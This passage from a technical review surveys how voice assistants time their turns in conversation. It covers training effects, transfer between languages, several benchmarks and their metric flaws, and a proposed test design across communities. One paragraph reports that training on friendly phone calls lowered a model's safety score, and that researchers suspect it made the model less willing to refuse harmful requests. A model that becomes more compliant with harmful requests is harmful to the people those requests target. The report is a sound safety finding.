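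Training can make a model murmur more often but worsen its timing, so the number of murmurs alone can mislead a developer. *Context Spanning* (Go, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retrained PersonaPlex on synthetic dialogues whose timing came from the Candor recordings. Although murmuring wasn't rewarded, the model went from one murmur every 40 seconds to about one every seven. In the same test, when a speaker only needed a listener, the model took the floor 78% of the time, up from 33%, and the timing of its murmurs became less like people's. It also took the floor in more pauses.

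The style of the recordings used to train timing can affect a model's safety. PersonaPlex's score on a set of safety tasks fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, but was 3.28 after training on Seamless Interaction. Ohashi and colleagues suspect that friendly, cooperative phone calls like those in Fisher make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Kyutai repeats the warning in *moshika rl seamless* (2026), the public description of the trained Moshi.

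People may not notice much of the improvement. Ohashi and colleagues used only automatic tests, but *DiffuPlex* (2026) compared PersonaPlex with its trained version using both automatic tests and human ratings. The trained version murmured almost three times as often and answered finished turns in less than half the time. Its average scores on the two human ratings were 3.93 and 4.09, against 3.90 and 4.10 for the original. In this comparison, training hardly changed how often the model took the floor in synthetic pauses (30%, down from 31%), whereas Ohashi and colleagues found a drop from 48% to 35%. Chang and colleagues measured 68% for the original PersonaPlex on the same benchmark, so the differences between laboratories are larger than the effect of training.

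### Does timing carry over to another language?

If timing learned in one language worked in others, a developer could train an assistant on English calls and use it for Japanese ones. In the clearest test, from 2024, Inoue and colleagues trained voice activity projection models on equal amounts of English, Mandarin and Japanese. These models predict who will be talking over the next two seconds. The table converts the results into the typical probability that each model gave to what actually happened next. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible futures would give 0.4%.

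| Trained on | Tested on English | Tested on Mandarin | Tested on Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.2% |
| Mandarin | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 3.7% | 1.8% | 9.7% |
| All three | 9.1% | 5.9% | 10.4% |

Some of what a model learns carries over to other languages, since every figure is well above 0.4%. But in Mandarin, the English model assigned the right future little more than half the probability that the Mandarin model did. One model can serve several languages if its training includes all of them, and the model trained on all three had learned to identify the language being spoken.

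Some of the poor transfer may be due to differences in situation rather than language, because only the Japanese recordings were travel-agency conversations. Separating the two effects would require recordings of the same kind of conversation in each language.

The later Japanese version of Moshi shows that the design works in another language, but not how much of the English timing carried over. Tests of the newer methods don't show this either, because Ohashi and colleagues ran theirs in English and Kim and colleagues' judges were all English speakers.

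Part of the reward scheme could adapt to a new language without being changed. With Korean recordings, rewarding the assistant for murmuring where the recorded listener did would lead it to murmur more, and more often in the middle of sentences. But the reward for answering quickly would push it towards the shortest possible gap in both Korean and Danish.

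## How can good timing be measured?

The four rewards that Ohashi and colleagues used in training closely match the four tests in Full-Duplex-Bench, which Guan-Ting Lin and colleagues introduced in 2025. Models trained with these rewards should do well on the benchmark, so it matters whether a high score means good timing.

A tester plays the model a recording and notes whether the model takes the turn. Silence and backchannels score 0, any other response scores 1, and the average score is the takeover rate. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (Soltani and Boulianne, 2026) describes what the first version measures.

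| What happens in the recording | Better takeover rate | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker pauses mid-turn | Low | None |
| The speaker talks at length | Low | How often the model murmurs, and how closely the timing matches a real listener's |
| The speaker finishes | High | Delay before the reply |
| The speaker interrupts | High | Delay, and a language model's rating of the reply from 0 to 5 |

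The delay measure can make a model's timing look excellent even when it interrupts the user. According to *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics*, a reply that starts before the end of the user's turn counts as having no delay. If a model starts one reply a second early and another 0.6 seconds late, its average delay is therefore 0.3 seconds.

### An assistant that never speaks

Suppose a test has 100 pauses and 100 finished turns.

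| Assistant | Takes the floor in pauses | Takes the floor after finished turns | Takeover rate overall | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Always speaks | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

An assistant that always stays silent gets a perfect score for pauses and the worst score for finished turns. An assistant with perfect timing can have the same overall takeover rate as one that decides by coin flip, so no single takeover rate can rank systems. Counting correct decisions works better, but the result depends on the mix of pauses and finished turns. With 300 pauses and 100 finished turns, the silent assistant would be right 75% of the time.

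Subtracting the pause rate from the finished-turn rate gives the first three assistants a score of 0 and the perfect one 100. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) uses this score, but it too can be similar for systems that behave very differently. In the paper's English conversations, a system called DuplexCascade took the floor in 0.3% of pauses and after 69.6% of finished turns, a difference of 69 points. A version of Moshi with extra reinforcement learning took it in 25.5% of pauses and after 95.8% of finished turns, a difference of 70. DuplexCascade took 4.9 seconds on average to answer, and Moshi took 0.6. Yuki would probably prefer DuplexCascade, and Mark would probably prefer Moshi.

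### Later versions of Full-Duplex-Bench

*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when someone speaks while the assistant is talking. The assistant should answer an interruption, but carry on through an "uh-huh", a remark to another person or a voice in the background. The benchmark measures how soon the assistant stops and how soon it speaks again.

OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime stopped within 0.23 seconds when interrupted and answered 78% of interruptions. But it also answered 91% of remarks meant for someone else, such as "Hey Grandma, I'm fine." Amazon's Nova Sonic carried on after 98% of backchannels, but also after 71% of real interruptions. These systems are old now, but their results show why a test needs all four kinds of overlap.

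Version 2 replaced fixed recordings with an automated examiner that talks to the system, asks follow-up questions and interrupts, so the conversation can adapt to what the system says. Fukuda and colleagues point out that no two systems therefore have quite the same conversation, which makes small differences between systems hard to interpret.

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people hesitating and correcting themselves, with requests that took several steps in other software. GPT-Realtime completed 60% of the requests at the first attempt and interrupted in 13.5% of cases. Gemini Live 3.1 was the fastest, at 4.25 seconds, but took its turn only 78% of the time. All the systems had trouble with self-corrections like the carrier's "dieciocho mil... no".

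The interruption count can be too strict. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that often says something like "Okay, I am here" when a user hesitates. These remarks raise its interruption rate, although the system keeps listening and usually still hears the whole request. Some users may well find the remarks intrusive, and OpenAI advises developers against a similar one, but the count doesn't measure how users react.

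### Catching the end of a turn

Many products use a separate turn detector, which developers can test without judging any replies. *TURNBENCH* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 hours of recorded conversation between 53 pairs of voice actors, covering six types of conversation, including casual talk, arguments and lessons. Three people labelled each stretch of speech. A detector gets credit for catching the end of a turn if it responds no more than 0.25 seconds before the end or 3 seconds after it. The public ranking orders systems by the share of turn ends they catch, but places any system with false alarms in more than 15% of pauses below all the others.

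These are five of the 14 systems tested.

| System | Turn ends caught | False alarms in pauses | Median delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's silence timer | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 |
| Voice activity projection | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 |
| OpenAI's semantic detector | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 |

The delays for Gemini and Moshi include the time to produce a reply, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. Among the systems that kept false alarms low, voice activity projection was the best. It also caught 94.5% of interruptions, with false alarms on 10.7% of backchannels and noises, but took about a second to do so. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the predictors they could, probably including voice activity projection, on 104 hours of similar conversation, but tested the commercial tools as they were.

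People in the recordings typically started 151 ms before the other person finished, even with interruptions excluded. Since the test allows only 250 ms, a model that copied their timing would start too early to get credit for some turn ends.

Every system tested on interruptions raised false alarms more often in casual talk than in arguments. Casual talk has more backchannels, so a detector that does well in English may do worse in Korean, where listeners use them more. TurnBench can't test this because all its conversations are in English. It also excludes the 14% of labelled events on which the labellers didn't agree closely enough. Most of these disagreements were about whether an overlapping remark took the floor, so the benchmark leaves out many cases on which Hilton's two groups of listeners would probably disagree.

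### Whose clock?

*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) played the same synthetic speech to seven systems. GPT-Live passed 86% of the timing items, Gemini Live 77% and GPT-Realtime 70%.

He and colleagues timed replies where the user would hear them, so the results include network delay. Only GPT-Live's server reports its own clock. When they used that clock to remove a delay of about 1.5 seconds, GPT-Live's score fell to 56%. The user would have heard it stay silent in 23 of 30 pauses, but by the server's clock it spoke in 28 of the 30. Much of its apparent silence was due to network delay, so the same model might interrupt users on a faster connection much more often.

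Thirty pauses is also a small sample. Staying silent in 23 of them is compatible with a true rate from about 59% to 88%.

He and colleagues call their time limits "normative choices", and they changed some of them. One task required the assistant to speak within 50 to 300 ms of a keyword. Every system failed, so they relaxed the rule after the first round of grading. The original rule may have been unreasonable, but loosening it after seeing the scores makes it less useful as a standard.

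### Judging a silence by what the speaker wanted

Most of these tests count a slow answer as late, whatever the question. Shamsaie and Modarressi had at least three people label what the speaker wanted at each of 9,728 moments, most of them from real conversations. Five of the labels were for speakers who wanted an immediate answer, a considered answer, no answer to a rhetorical question, time to continue, or a murmur or other help from the listener. The sixth was for speakers who had abandoned their turn.

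For each label, they estimated when people respond and how often silence is acceptable. Silence was acceptable 5% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, 40% for a considered answer and 90% when the speaker wanted to continue. They then score an assistant's timing by its distance from human timing:

loss = ∫ w(t) (P(t) − R(t))² dt.

P(t) is the share of people who would have responded by time t. R(t) is 0 until the assistant responds and 1 afterwards. The weight w(t) makes some moments count more than others, depending on what the speaker wanted. The integral runs from 2 seconds before the end of the turn to 5 seconds after it. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to its largest possible value.

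Suppose 60% of people would answer a thoughtful question after exactly 2 seconds and the rest would say nothing. With equal weights, the largest possible loss is 7.

| Assistant | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Answers after 0.2 s | 1.8 × 1² + 3 × 0.4² = 2.28 | 0.67 |
| Answers after 2 s | 3 × 0.4² = 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Says nothing | 3 × 0.6² = 1.08 | 0.85 |

A test that rewards fast answers would rank the first assistant highest and the silent one lowest. The new score can reward typical timing over the variety people show. People who split 60–40 would average about 0.90, which is lower than the score of a machine that always answered after 2 seconds.

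On the full benchmark, the best system, gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86. People answered within a second 78% of the time when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but only 12% of the time when the speaker wanted a considered one. Moshi answered that fast at least 95% of the time in both cases. Moshi ranked second of eleven systems under rules like those of the first Full-Duplex-Bench, but tenth under the new rules. An assistant that never responds scored only 0.18 overall, but it scored 0.42 on pauses, higher than seven of the eleven systems.

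The labellers heard what happened next in each conversation, but an assistant has to decide before it happens. Shamsaie and Modarressi also fitted the human timings only to English recordings, though they have released the method for refitting them.

### Following instructions and finishing tasks

A tutor and a counsellor need different timing, so one standard won't suit both. *Instruct-FD* has 912 test cases in which a model gets an instruction such as "listen silently" or "interrupt if the user contradicts themselves". The same conversation often appears with different instructions. A language model judges a timed transcript.

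Google's Gemini Live did best, following instructions in 64.4% of cases. When told to interrupt, no model did so more than 11.7% of the time. The researchers also ran each conversation without the instruction. Fun-Audio-Chat listened quietly in 91% of cases when told to and in 93% when not told, so its high score reflects its default behavior. Gemini murmured in 50% of cases when told to and in 7.5% when not told, so it was responding to the instruction. The test uses synthetic speech and can't show whether the instructions are good ones.

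*τ-Voice* simulates customer-service calls in which the caller has a task, such as exchanging a puzzle, and sometimes interrupts the agent, says "mm-hmm" or speaks to someone else. The agent succeeds if the company's records end up correct. These are the results with accents, noise and interruptions.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Interruptions per 100 user turns | Sounds and side remarks correctly ignored |
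|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 38% | 84 | 57% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 14 | 6% |
| Google | 26% | 21 | 54% |

By comparison, GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. The voice models date from December 2025 to February 2026, and newer ones may do better. xAI's voice agent completed the most tasks but interrupted six times as often as OpenAI's, so task completion is a poor measure of timing. The simulated caller also has a perfect memory and more patience than a real caller, who might have lost track of the order number or hung up.

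### What people prefer

Developers can also ask people to judge the timing. To check their scores, Shamsaie and Modarressi had five raters judge 1,280 moments. The raters' ranking correlated at 0.81 with the new score, 0.46 with the older fixed-window scores and 0.39 with speed alone. A system that ranks higher on the older scores because it answers faster may therefore not please people more. The DiffuPlex comparison of PersonaPlex with its faster version suggested the same.

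Preference tests may not isolate timing. OpenAI's testers strongly preferred GPT-Live to its predecessor, but they were comparing voices and answers as well as timing. A developer can't learn from a preference alone whether to fix the pauses or the interruptions. Preferences also depend on the raters, and Hilton's listeners gave opposite verdicts on the same clips. Developers can best use human judgments to decide which moments are acceptable, then use automatic scores to find where a system misses them.

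### Tests outside English

Soltani and Boulianne made two French versions of Full-Duplex-Bench. One uses phone calls from 1996, mostly between Canadian friends and relatives. The other uses hotel bookings in which a hidden person played the part of a machine. The researchers also scored the people in the recordings as if they were models.

| | Took the floor in pauses | Took the floor after finished turns | Delay after finished turns (s) | Delay after interruptions (s) |
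|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, phone calls | 19.3% | 77.3% | 0.17 | 1.59 |
| PersonaPlex, phone calls | 44.7% | 78.7% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| People, hotel bookings | 4.0% | 99.0% | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| PersonaPlex, hotel bookings | 22.7% | 80.2% | 1.13 | 0.60 |

PersonaPlex answered interruptions more than a second faster than people did. This improved its score, even though it was answering French speakers in English. Soltani and Boulianne conclude that optimising such scores can conflict with natural conversation.

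The friends' 19.3% in pauses may not be a fault either. The test counts a silence as a pause if it lasts more than 0.7 seconds and the same person then continues. Some of these silences probably follow a complete sentence, where a listener could reasonably start speaking. Like Ben's silence after "It's on this card", they count as pauses only because the same person went on speaking.

Fukuda and colleagues tested two Japanese models based on Moshi. J-Moshi took the floor in 22.8% of pauses but after only 31.5% of finished turns. LLM-jp-Moshi took it in 69.1% of pauses and after 84.0% of finished turns. Neither distinguished pauses from finished turns nearly as well as the English Moshi models did.

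The test applies the same definitions to both languages and counts a change of speaker as an interruption if the overlap lasts more than 0.4 seconds. By that rule, about an hour of Japanese conversation contained 269 interruptions and about an hour of English contained 119. Nobody asked the speakers whether they felt interrupted, so the Japanese speakers may not have felt interrupted twice as often. They may simply overlap more, or the difference may come from the choice of recordings.

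Fukuda and colleagues also mention a Chinese extension of Full-Duplex-Bench and HumDial, a 2026 competition with tests in Chinese and English. IndicFDB adds ten Indian languages.

### When ordinary manners fail the test

InteractionBench fails a reply that starts more than 50 ms before the user finishes. In the 2009 recordings, 40% of Japanese answers to yes/no questions overlapped the question by at least 120 ms. An assistant that timed its answers as those speakers did would therefore fail on at least 40% of such questions.

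A benchmark with a single target time can also penalise replies that are slow out of politeness. Suppose that in some community a quick answer to an older person seems curt, and a polite speaker waits about 750 ms before replying. A benchmark with a target of 200 ms passes any reply within 300 ms of that target. If reply times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 ms, an assistant that aims for 200 ms passes 68% of the time and one that aims for 750 ms passes 20%. Training the second assistant to pass more often would make its replies to older people seem curt.

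Accepting anything up to 1.5 seconds would let both assistants pass most of the time, but the test would no longer distinguish the curt one from the polite one. The acceptable range has to come from people in the community.

### A test across communities

A fairer test could start with four groups: Danish speakers in Denmark, Japanese speakers in Japan, people in England who grew up speaking English, and people in England who learned it later, like Yuki. The last two groups would show whether a country is too broad a category. The test could work like this:

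1. Record people in each group reading out a number, asking a favour, telling a story and correcting an assistant. They should use their own words, because a translated script could bring its original timing with it.
2. Before testing any system, ask five local raters to mark every moment in each recording when a reply would be welcome, when only a murmur would, and when silence is best. Like the group-chat members in Wang and colleagues' study, raters will probably agree more on which moments are acceptable than on which is best.
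3. Accept any moment that at least three raters accept, and publish the disagreements.
4. Play the recordings to the assistants, to a program that never speaks, to one that answers every silence, and to local people hearing them for the first time. Time each reply where the user would hear it, and report the network delay separately.
5. Report early, late and missing replies separately for each group, and for the tenth of speakers in each group who pause longest.
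6. Move some replies earlier or later in steps of 300 ms and ask new local raters how polite and how willing the assistant sounds. This would check whether the accepted moments are the right ones.

The sample has to be large enough to detect a difference that matters, such as an assistant that replies at an acceptable moment 80% of the time for one group and 70% for another. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula gives

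n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 0.1² ≈ 290 moments per group.

This assumes that the moments are independent, but moments from the same person tend to be alike. If each speaker provides ten moments with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, to about 810 moments, or 82 speakers, per group. Four groups also allow six comparisons between pairs. Keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% means replacing 1.96 with 2.64, which raises the number needed to about 126 speakers per group, or 504 in all.

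If five raters judge each of the 5,040 moments and each judgment takes half a minute, the rating would take about 210 hours. Each group should have dozens of raters, so that a few people's tastes don't decide what counts as polite.

Even this sample would include only about 13 of the longest-pausing speakers in each group. If an assistant replied acceptably to them 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The test should therefore recruit extra people who pause for a long time, including people who stutter.
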